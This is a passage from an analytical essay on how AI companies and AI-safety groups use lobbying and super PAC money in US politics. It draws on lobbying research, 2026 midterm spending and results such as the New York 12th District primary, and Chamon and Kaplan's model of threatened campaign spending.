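Neither paper studied AI, but the same problem arises when a senator's adviser and favourite think tank share a funder focused on AI safety. An AI company could also create it by funding a business group or university centre that opposes a reporting rule. Unlike the company, a foundation worried about AI risk usually has no product to protect.

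### Why the richer side often loses

Money does not appear to have this much effect at every stage. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) found that the side with more resources won between 45 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on which resource they measured. They chose 98 lobbying issues at random, identified everyone on each side and followed the issues for four years. Resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure.

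One reason is that the sides were mixed. Telephone companies seeking to abolish a tax on calls, for example, recruited consumer groups, which shared their aim and brought them public sympathy. Another reason is that a serious attempt to change policy usually provokes an equally serious defence. One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. The richer side won six of the seven cases in which it was defending existing policy, and got some change in five of the 12 in which it wanted change.

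Defending existing policy was a bigger advantage than having money. About 60 per cent of the campaigns had changed nothing by the end of the study. The president's position also mattered a great deal. The researchers estimated that existing policy had an 88 per cent chance of surviving two years if the administration was not trying to change it, and 29 per cent if it was.

These results fit McKay's better than they seem to, because Baumgartner and colleagues asked who won a whole issue, such as trade with China, while McKay asked who got a particular sentence into a bill. Money can have little effect on who wins an issue and still have a good deal of effect on a bill's wording. The weak correlation between spending and results is also partly due to groups spending more when they are in trouble. If a company doubles its lobbying because it expects to lose, and then loses by less than it otherwise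 would have, comparing its spending with the result will make the money look useless.

In AI policy, existing policy favors whichever side wants Congress to do nothing. That is the industry side when Congress considers federal safety duties, and the safety side when it considers preemption, because state laws stand unless Congress overrides them. Leading the Future therefore has the harder task in seeking preemption. The finding about presidents suggests that the access Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had to Trump could matter more than a large lobbying budget.

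### How AI companies lobby

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in 2024 about how companies influence American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. These counts reflect which methods the experts had noticed and don't measure how well the methods worked. They do suggest that people close to the process were already worried about influence before the AI super PACs existed.

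Lobbying reports give a rough idea of how much companies spend. The table shows what six companies reported for April to June 2026, as compiled by Issue One.

| Company | Federal lobbying, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Meta spent $7.1 million on lobbying in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026). It spent $5.9 million in the third, the most of any big technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Its nine-month total was about $19 million. The third-quarter figure was barely higher than the $5.8 million of a year earlier, reported in Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Much of Meta's lobbying also concerns privacy, online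 safety and other subjects, so these figures don't measure its spending on AI alone. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) put lobbyists' earnings from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025.

Lobbying spending by the specialist AI companies has grown faster, from a lower base. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It lobbied on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and its lobbyists met members of the House and Senate and White House officials, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic also outspent OpenAI in both quarters of that half-year, so anyone who sees OpenAI's lobbying as a sign of undue influence has at least as much reason to be concerned about Anthropic's.

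These lobbying budgets are small compared with the companies' other political spending, the reverse of the pattern Hall and Deardorff described. Anthropic spent about $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, less than a tenth of what it gave Public First Action that year. Meta's $65 million for state super PACs would cover more than two years of its federal lobbying at the recent rate. But a lobbying budget mostly pays for people, who can work on a bill for months. Issue One counted 111 lobbyists for Alphabet and 86 for Meta in the second quarter.

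Chip exports show how hard it is to tell whether lobbying worked. Nvidia increased its lobbying spending sevenfold in 2025, to $4.9 million. After the increase began, the Trump administration lifted a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, as Nvidia wanted. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* presents this as one of the ways the government rewarded big spenders. Anthropic was lobbying for tighter controls at the time and lost. However, Trump allowed the sales on condition that the government got a share of the revenue, which gave him his own reason to approve them, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could speak to him directly, so a few million dollars of lobbying is not the most likely explanation.

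Lobbying spending also rises with the threat of regulation. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes a spike in the third quarter of 2026, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of stricter rules. Whether or not strict rules are adopted, the outcome alone will not show what the lobbyists achieved.

### Lobbying without super PACs

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, gives some idea of what companies can achieve without super PACs, which European politics does not have. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that Time magazine published the next year. Earlier drafts of the act had suggested that such models should count as high-risk, but the version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left this out and gave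 the models' developers a separate, shorter list of duties.

The change came after OpenAI's lobbying and was in the direction the company wanted. But Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, and legislators could see for themselves that most uses of a general-purpose model are harmless. OpenAI may have helped persuade them, though it is hard to say how much.

Mistral, a French AI developer, had powerful allies but less success. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company and argued against strict rules for models like its own. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for developers of such models. The three governments also wanted European companies to catch up with American ones, which gave them reason to take this position even without lobbying. The final EU AI Act still included binding duties, with heavier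 ones for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

Companies had more success after the law was in force. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses of AI by up to 16 months. The Commission might have proposed a delay anyway, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late and the Trump administration was attacking European technology rules. It did not propose pausing the main duties on general-purpose models, which had taken effect in August.

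American companies can lobby in the same ways, and they can also threaten to spend money on elections. So if Congress or a state legislature delays a rule or narrows a definition after a super PAC appears, ordinary lobbying is one of the other explanations to rule out before attributing the change to the super PAC.

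## Did AI money decide elections in 2026?

Super PACs, unlike lobbyists, can help choose who writes the law. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Both networks backed some winners, but whether their money produced any of those wins depends in large part on how much political advertising can sway voters.

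### What advertising can do

Kalla and Broockman, who ran the experiment on access to Congress, also combined 49 field experiments on persuasion, nine of them their own, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). In a typical experiment, a campaign contacted randomly chosen voters by post, by phone or on the doorstep and left other voters alone. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate was that contact had no effect, on average, on which candidate people chose in a general election. Most voters already know which party they prefer by then. Contact early in a campaign sometimes persuaded people, but the effect usually faded before election day. Campaigns did persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't help them choose.

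Few of those experiments tested television. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) studied races from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets. People in such counties are much alike but may see very different numbers of advertisements. The candidate who ran more advertisements gained votes, mainly because some viewers changed their minds rather than because more supporters turned out. The effect was much larger in races below the presidential level, probably because voters know less about those candidates.

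AI money should therefore have mattered most in primaries for open House seats, and least in heavily covered Senate races. Even then, it could change the winner only if the race was close. If a network's advertising shifts the margin by two percentage points in each of 50 races, but only three would otherwise have ended within two points, it can change at most three results.

### The trouble with win rates

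Donors' groups like to quote their candidates' win rate. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92 per cent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, grouped the races by how uncertain the result was.

| Fairshake's races, 2026 | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
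| Competitive | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Both together | 84 of 92 | 91% |

Only the 18 competitive races provide much evidence of whether the money affected results. If each had been a coin toss and Fairshake's advertising had done nothing, its candidates would still have won ten or more of them about 41 per cent of the time. The overall win rate is less useful because Fairshake could have raised it to 96 per cent, without changing any result, by sending small cheques to another 100 certain winners.

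About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to the losing side. The largest loss was in Ohio, where the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won. Fairshake's candidates won 56 per cent of their 18 races, but this is poor evidence either way about the effect of the money without an estimate of how many they would have won otherwise. If they would have won only five, for example, the effect was large.

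### The same split for the AI networks

By CNBC's count, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won their primaries, one, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, lost, and two had yet to face voters. That 96 per cent win rate in decided races looks as good as Fairshake's record. But AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win, as the technology lobbyist Adam Kovacevich pointed out in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

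At least five of the network's candidates, Jackson among them, faced contested primaries for seats they did not hold, and the other four won.

- Melissa Bean won a Democratic primary in Illinois with more than $1 million of help, according to Fox News.
- Chris Gober won a Republican primary in Texas with $750,000 of advertising behind him.
- Jessica Steinmann won another Republican primary in Texas, where the network spent $500,000.
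- Laurie Buckhout beat a crowded Republican field in North Carolina.

Research suggests that advertising works in races like these, so the money may well have helped. But four wins in five races are too few to show that it did, and the network chose its candidates knowing something about their chances. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) noted that Steinmann also had President Trump's endorsement, which helps a great deal in a Republican primary.

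The general election offered much less evidence of whether AI money decided races. Sledge compared the spending records with independent race ratings a few days before the vote and found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, nearly half in South Carolina and most of the rest on safe seats. Some of the money spent on safe seats did little for the network's cause even when the candidate won. Hashim and Irwin (2026) pointed out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the network spent $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

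Gage lists the main contested general elections for each network. Sorting them by party gives this result:

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won | 1 of 4 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won | 5 of 9 |

Public First's 56 per cent happens to match Fairshake's rate in competitive races, and Leading the Future's 25 per cent is much worse. With so few races, the rates depend heavily on which ones are counted as competitive. Gage counts three competitive races for Leading the Future, all lost, and treats its one Democratic win separately. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina. In this table, the candidate's party matters far more than the network backing them.

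### The New York primary

The two networks' most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, which covers part of Manhattan. Sledge counts $21.3 million that they spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, which was 42 per cent of their primary spending.

Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future had made him its main target, spending about $8 million against him. Rogelberg reports that safety groups spent $19 million supporting him, and Stan attributes about $15 million of that to Public First. The trackers' totals differ slightly. Bores lost to another state assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent of the vote. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third.

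Outside spending was close to even, with about $18 million working against Bores and $19 million working for him. The $18 million includes Leading the Future's attacks on Bores and $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put behind Lasher. Without Bloomberg's money, the winning side looks poorer.

Lasher also wanted to regulate AI. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. On election night he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them, and he later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The candidate Leading the Future opposed had lost, but the seat went to someone who supports much the same laws. Public First had spent about twice as much and did not get the victory it wanted. Kovacevich thought it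 had hoped to say that it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

So the result fails the first part of the three-part test for Leading the Future, because policy did not move toward its position. The attacks may still have cost Bores the seat. But Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that a backlash against its attacks lifted him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

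Calvin's account is plausible, and it helps explain why Leading the Future did not celebrate. But little-known candidates often rise in the polls during a campaign, and $19 million of supportive advertising could have raised Bores's standing without any backlash. The closeness of the race also weakens Calvin's conclusion, because if only a few thousand votes separated the two men, a small effect from either the $8 million of attacks or Bloomberg's $10 million could have decided the result.

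Measuring the effect of AI money would require knowing how Bores would have done if Leading the Future had ignored him. He would have faced no attacks, but he would probably also have received much less help from Public First and much less press attention. Observers had expected Lasher to win anyway. I think AI money made Bores famous and may have changed the margin in either direction, but probably made little difference to how the district's next representative would vote on AI.

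### South Carolina and the races where the two sides met

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other general-election candidate. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on her, according to Stan. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". No Democrat had won a Senate race in the state since 1998.

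Graham's loss shows only that the money was not enough in this race. Research suggests that advertising has little effect in prominent Senate races, and Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas that night. The nickname may also have hurt Graham, and support from a network with its own committee for backers of data centres probably made the nickname easier to use.

In three other general elections, industry-side and safety-side groups backed opposing candidates. Florida's 25th District is the most informative of these because it reversed the usual partisan pattern. Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, which weakens the case that the Public First network's money explains the victories of the Democrats it backed elsewhere.

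In Montana's 1st District, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint, and in North Carolina's 1st the network backed Buckhout again. Guardrails Alliance opposed both candidates, and both lost. One advertisement attacked Buckhout for her support from an AI super PAC, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026). North Carolina was thus one of the few places where voters heard about the money itself, but Buckhout was also running as a Republican in a very bad year for the party.

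### The Democratic wave

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and the candidates' party alone explains most of the AI networks' wins and losses. In the contested races that Gage lists, every Democrat whom either network backed won, and seven of the eight Republicans they backed lost. The exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whose main opponent was an independent.

Other groups' spending followed the same pattern. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculates how much of each group's spending supported the winning side, counting money spent for the winner or against the loser.

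| Super PAC | Party it supports | General-election spending in decided races | Share on the winning side |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLF PAC | Republican | $345.1 million | 3% |
| WinSenate | Democratic | $281.5 million | 100% |
| HMP | Democratic | $275.8 million | 91% |
| CLF | Republican | $221.5 million | 4% |

A national swing helped the Democratic groups, and it is unlikely that they were 25 times better at making advertisements. Across all groups, 44 per cent of general-election money backed winners, so a poor record was common in 2026. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

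The side with more outside money won 230 of the 332 decided two-candidate races, or 69 per cent. Donors prefer candidates who are likely to win, so this figure does not show that the money decided those races.

The same caution applies to the groups with the best record, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which could claim that all 11 of their general-election targets lost. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten people. Nine were Republicans, and Gage herself warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate. The wave cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in California, but one race is little evidence, and a sitting member can lose for many local reasons.

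The wave does not explain the primary results, because the candidates in a primary all belong to one party. Leading the Future's primary wins are therefore better evidence that its money was effective than its November losses are that it wasn't, though it won many of those primaries because it tended to back favourites.

### Data centres and what voters cared about

The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives anger over data centres a similar role. If these accounts are right, public opinion outweighed the industry's money, and the safety side's money mostly supported views that voters were already adopting.

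The best evidence comes from local ballot measures, where people voted directly on data centres. The industry lost 40 of 41, in ten states, with almost 20 in Ohio alone. Its one win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These votes show strong opposition in the places that held them, but towns usually hold such votes because many residents are already angry about a project. The results don't show how the average American feels, or whether someone who votes against a data centre will also vote against a member of Congress.

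Polls on how much AI mattered to voters seem to contradict each other. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their vote, while 22 per cent named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 per cent called AI the country's most important problem. But in NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

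Most of the gap comes from how the questions were asked. A voter can name only one most important issue but can call any number of them a major factor, and many people will agree when a pollster suggests one. Someone worried about her electricity bill might answer "the economy" to the Times and "a major factor" to NBC, and mean the same thing by both. Hashim and colleagues conclude that AI fed into wider worries about corruption, jobs and bills, and that no candidate could credibly claim to have won or lost because of it. That seems right for Congress. A small group of voters who care intensely about AI could still decide a close race, as Public First's Brad Carson argues, but nobody has yet identified a race where they did.

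One could test the data-centre explanation by comparing Democratic gains in counties with large planned projects with those in similar counties without them. Equal gains would suggest that data centres mattered little.

### Advertisements that leave out AI

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that both networks' advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future's Democratic arm told voters in Utah that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm promoted Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also tailored their messages to each party's voters when supporting the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred, both in Texas.

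The networks had a practical reason to advertise on subjects other than AI. If few voters rank AI first, an advertisement about Trump or the cost of living will probably win more votes. The industry side also risked reminding people of something they dislike if it mentioned AI. In an NBC News poll in March, 57 per cent of voters said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

Advertisements that don't mention AI can still help donors get friendlier members of Congress, even if voters choose those members for their views on Trump. But leaving AI out undermines any claim that the winners have a mandate on AI policy. After the Texas and North Carolina primaries, Leading the Future said that its three winners would be "champions for innovation in Congress", but Texans who voted for a candidate promoted as a MAGA warrior had not been asked about federal preemption. Public First called the November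 results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. The Democratic winners it backed have no better claim to a mandate on AI policy in races where its advertisements didn't mention AI.

The candidates' own campaigns talked about technology more openly. Tech Oversight, which wants stricter regulation of technology companies, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding the industry accountable, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Winners who ran on such messages have a stronger claim that voters knew their position. But most of the advertisements that Tech Oversight describes tied technology companies to corruption or the cost of living, which is different from asking for independent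 tests of advanced models.

### How to isolate the effect

Counting more wins and losses will not soon show whether AI money decides elections. Suppose the money raises a candidate's chance of winning a toss-up race from 50 to 60 per cent, which would be a large effect. To have a good chance of detecting it, a researcher would need nearly 400 toss-up races with the money and as many without it, assigned at random, but the whole House has only 435 seats.

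Voters are much easier to study because there are so many of them. In 2006, Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign in Texas let political scientists randomly choose when and where to run about $2 million of early advertising. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) found that the advertisements had a strong effect on support for Perry, but that most of it disappeared within about a week. A super PAC could run the same experiment by withholding its advertisements from random television markets, or from random households for post and online video, and comparing opinion in the groups with and without the advertisements just before the election.

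Without the networks' help, researchers could use the boundaries between television markets, as Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw did. Some counties in South Carolina receive stations from Charlotte or Augusta, and others from Columbia. If Leading the Future bought more advertising time in one market than another, comparing the vote for Graham in neighbouring counties on either side of the boundary would give some idea of the advertising's effect. This would not work in New York's 12th District, which lies entirely within one market.

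Testing Calvin's theory of a backlash would require a different experiment. Researchers could show an attack on a candidate like Bores to two random groups of voters and tell only one group that AI investors had paid for it. If the informed group liked the candidate more than a third group that saw no attack did, the money could have backfired in the way he describes. The experiment would not measure the effects of press coverage or of rival donors who give in response.

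## Can the threat of spending change behaviour?

A politician who changes position to avoid an attack leaves little trace in campaign finance records, because the attack never happens. If this is common, election spending understates the influence of the people with the money. Economists have worked out how such influence could operate, and Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, gives some idea of whether it does.

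### Money held in reserve

Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, propose threats as an answer to Tullock's puzzle of why companies give so little to politicians who control so much. Their model has two candidates and one interest group, such as the sugar industry, which cares about a single policy and not about who wins. Voters dislike the policy, but advertising sways some of them. The group first tells each candidate how much it will give, depending on what both candidates promise. The candidates, who want only to win, then decide how far to support the policy.

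If candidate A refuses, the group gives as much as it can to her opponent, B. She will therefore support the policy up to the point where it costs her as many votes as that gift would. In the simplest version of the model, with lost votes measured in the advertising dollars needed to win them back, the most the group can get from her is:

support from A = threatened gift to B + actual gift to A − actual gift to B

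Suppose the group gives candidate A $2,000 and threatens to give her opponent, B, $10,000 if A refuses to support it. It gets $12,000 worth of support from A. By threatening to give A $10,000 if B refuses, it also gets $8,000 worth from B, who receives nothing. In a very close race, the group can get $10,000 worth of support from each candidate without giving money to either.

The sugar industry's 17 committees gave House candidates $1.2 million in the 1998 elections. Eleven of them had at least $10,000 in reserve, the legal limit on what each could give one candidate. Together, those eleven could threaten to give $110,000 to any House winner's opponent. Across all 435 seats, that threat came to $48 million, 40 times what the industry's committees gave. The 17 committees had only $800,000 in reserve, enough to punish about seven members, but the same reserve can threaten every member as long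 as few defy it.

Chamon and Kaplan checked the model against House elections from 1984 to 1990. It predicts that groups that give to both parties will not fund both sides of the same race, and they rarely did, even in the closest contests. It also predicts that these groups will favour safe winners. Candidates who won easily received an average of about $182,000 from them, compared with $133,000 for candidates in closer races. But both patterns have simpler explanations. A company that funds a member's opponent may lose the member's goodwill, and a company that wants meetings will fund people who are sure to be in office.

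Chamon and Kaplan acknowledge that explicit threats are hard to document. Their main example of retaliation is the tobacco industry, whose committees cut the share of their donations going to Democrats from 49 per cent in 1990 to 21 per cent in 1998, after Democrats had backed laws and lawsuits against the industry. The industry was willing to punish a party, but the prospect of losing donations had not stopped Democrats from backing those measures.

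Before 2010, caps on campaign contributions also limited how much interest groups could threaten to give. Chamon and Kaplan predicted that *Citizens United* would increase these groups' influence but might lead the largest ones to spend less, since they could get more through threats alone.

### When a legislator gives way

The argument reduces to a simple condition. A legislator gives way when:

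chance of being targeted × damage if targeted > cost of changing position

The force of the threat depends on how much a member's position raises the chance that the fund will attack her. If the fund will attack her anyway, the threat gives her no reason to change her position. The harm from an attack and the harm from changing position can both be measured in percentage points of her chance of re-election.

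In a hypothetical example, 30 members of Congress sponsor a bill that would require audits of AI developers. A fund with $20 million announces that it will spend $10 million against each of two sponsors, without saying which. Each sponsor has a 1 in 15 chance of being targeted, which would cut her chance of re-election by 30 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill therefore lowers her chance by 2 points on average. Dropping it would annoy some voters and lower her chance by 1 point, so she drops it. The other 29 make the same calculation and drop it too. The bill has lost all its sponsors but the fund has spent nothing, so a researcher who compared spending with votes would miss the effect of the threat.

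| Invented case | Chance of attack | Damage | Expected loss | Cost of dropping the bill | Does she drop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 sponsors | 6.7% | 30 points | 2 points | 1 point | Yes |
| 100 sponsors | 2% | 30 points | 0.6 points | 1 point | No |
| 30 sponsors, and a rival fund defends them | 6.7% | 10 points | 0.7 points | 1 point | No |
| 30 sponsors of a very popular bill | 6.7% | 30 points | 2 points | 3 points | No |

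A fund that can afford two attacks may frighten 30 sponsors but not 100. It can do better by promising to attack whichever two sponsors are most prominent. Each of those two faces a certain loss of 30 points and drops out. The next two are then the most prominent, so they drop out too, and this continues until no sponsors are left. But if the first two of 30 sponsors refused to drop out, attacking them would use up the fund's money and leave the other 28 safe.

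The fund also has to seem willing to carry out the threat. Once a member has voted against the fund's wishes, spending $10 million against her will not change that vote. The fund gains from punishing her only if it helps to elect someone friendlier or persuades other legislators to take the next threat seriously.

### Fairshake and the cryptocurrency votes

Fairshake carried out its threats in public. It had raised about $203 million for the 2024 elections, according to The Block's *Key Democratic patron Ron Conway departs from top crypto super PAC Fairshake* (2024). It spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, then announced a $12 million campaign against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democratic chair of the Banking Committee, and eventually spent about $40 million. Porter and Brown both lost. Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat almost immediately,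 declaring, "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate", as White recounts.

Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points that year and Brown lost by less than four, so Brown might well have lost without Fairshake's spending. But deterrence depends only on whether other politicians believed Fairshake had beaten him. White thinks much of the industry's leverage in Congress comes from politicians' fear of being beaten in this way.

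Two House votes allow a rough comparison. In May 2024, 71 Democrats voted for FIT21, a bill to regulate cryptocurrency markets in ways the industry wanted. In July 2025, after Fairshake had spent its money and Brown had lost, 78 Democrats voted for a similar bill, the CLARITY Act. Most of the Democratic support therefore existed before Brown's defeat. The totals do not show how many members changed their minds, because some had left the House and others may have switched in opposite directions.

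Some leading Democrats also wanted a law before the election. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and Democratic donor who had given Fairshake $500,000, broke with the super PAC over its plan to attack Brown. He told other donors that the attack would undermine Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer's efforts to pass cryptocurrency legislation, according to CoinDesk's *Top Democratic Donor Leaves Crypto Super PAC* (2024).

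The comparison may understate deterrence. Fairshake already had a large fund and had already attacked Porter when the House voted in May 2024, so some of the 71 may have been responding to it. But Trump was promoting cryptocurrency by 2025, which gave politicians other reasons to support the industry. Policy moved Fairshake's way after the money arrived, which meets the first two parts of the three-part test, but politicians' earlier agreement with the industry explains most of the votes at least as well as fear of Fairshake's spending does.

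### Leading the Future's threat

Leading the Future set out to repeat this, and Alex Bores was the obvious target. The New York legislature had already passed his RAISE Act, so attacking him could not change his vote on it, but it could discourage legislators elsewhere from sponsoring similar bills.

After Bores lost his primary, Leading the Future did not boast as Fairshake had. Its election-night statement left out his name and stressed its support for "strong and smart guardrails", according to an article on the website of the advocacy group Encode. The article also cites the commentator Dean Ball, who thought that the winner, Micah Lasher, might do the industry more harm than Bores because Lasher supported a moratorium on data centres. A legislator in another state could have concluded that opposing Leading the Future was dangerous for Bores, but that his defeat had not helped the industry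 much.

Since then, some candidates and campaign workers have clearly defied the threat. Three weeks before the November election, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI. At the time, Leading the Future and its affiliates still had more than $20 million, according to Hashim and Irwin. Some Republican candidates broke with Trump to demand stricter rules. About 100 Democratic campaign workers signed a letter urging party leaders to reject the network's money (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). In September, efforts in both parties to regulate AI were intensifying across the country, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). This suggests that the threat did not frighten legislators in general.

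The threat of spending may still have frightened some legislators. Defiance will always be easier to document than retreat, because a candidate who defies a super PAC has every reason to advertise it, while a legislator who drops a bill out of fear has every reason to give another explanation. Fear can also lead politicians to weaken a bill rather than drop it. Governor Kathy Hochul changed the RAISE Act after Leading the Future launched, for example, but ordinary lobbying could explain her changes equally well.

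Leading the Future also weakened its own threat by backing a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which showed legislators that they could support a strict safety bill and still get the group's help. Greg Brockman described his political giving as more a reward than a threat. In a WIRED interview reported by Attack of the Fanboy, he praised the few politicians who support AI "despite realizing it's not the most popular thing".

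The larger difference from cryptocurrency is that AI regulation is popular, so a member risks more votes by siding with the industry. Few voters cared how Congress regulated digital tokens. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued the day before the New York primary that the cryptocurrency method does not work for AI, pointing to the support Bores had gained since the attacks began. His defeat makes "spectacular failure" look premature, though she may still be right about the method. Hashim and Irwin's stronger claim, that no amount of super PAC money can overcome voters' desire for regulation, goes too far. Voters may want AI regulated and still not notice when a sponsor removes a penalty or raises a revenue threshold, and on such details a threat could work much as it does in Chamon and Kaplan's model.

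### Protection and threats from the safety side

Chamon and Kaplan studied only one interest group, but a legislator who sponsors an AI bill can expect help from another. In the New York race, Public First spent more for Bores than Leading the Future spent against him. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, who has long supported AI safety laws. Such spending should make legislators more willing to sponsor AI bills, even if the candidate it supports loses, as long as they expect similar help.

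The safety side can make threats too. By mid-October Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported, which gave other candidates a reason to refuse its help. A politician who refused for that reason, or who dropped her support for preemption because she feared Public First, would be deterred in the same sense. This would be just as hard to prove, since she could say she was following public opinion.

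### Donors who back out

In Chamon and Kaplan's model, a threat costs a group nothing unless someone defies it. But Leading the Future's threat caused its donors considerable trouble even before the spending began to fail. OpenAI employees saw Brockman's gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and some gave money to the other side.

The network had said that Brockman and his wife would give $50 million. In February 2026 it told the New York Times that the second half would come in the first quarter, but according to Stan, the second half had not arrived by the end of June. Brockman told staff in a Slack message that month that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to give more. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the reversal to staff pressure. That pressure probably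 mattered, but Brockman had also said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions.

The public did not learn of the message until 30 September, so for most of the year a legislator who believed the February promise would have overestimated the fund by $25 million. The missing money could still deter people as well as real money would, until somebody checked the filings.

Conway, who had left Fairshake in 2024, backed Leading the Future a year later and also regretted that. Jay Carney, who works for him, said Conway wished he had never given to it, according to a Politico report cited by Hashim and Irwin. The lead committee reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI had also moved closer to the people the network was meant to discourage. On the company's behalf, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window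 is open. We need to act*. OpenAI also backed two bipartisan bills that would force AI developers to undergo independent audits, and a sponsor of such a bill could now cite that support in her defence.

These events make an attack less likely because they leave fewer donors willing to pay for one. Election losses also reduce the damage legislators expect an attack to do. The cryptocurrency industry failed to keep Brown from returning to the Senate in 2026, and Stan reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost. The Democratic wave explains many of these defeats, so they are weak evidence of how well the advertising works, but politicians may not make that distinction when judging the threat.

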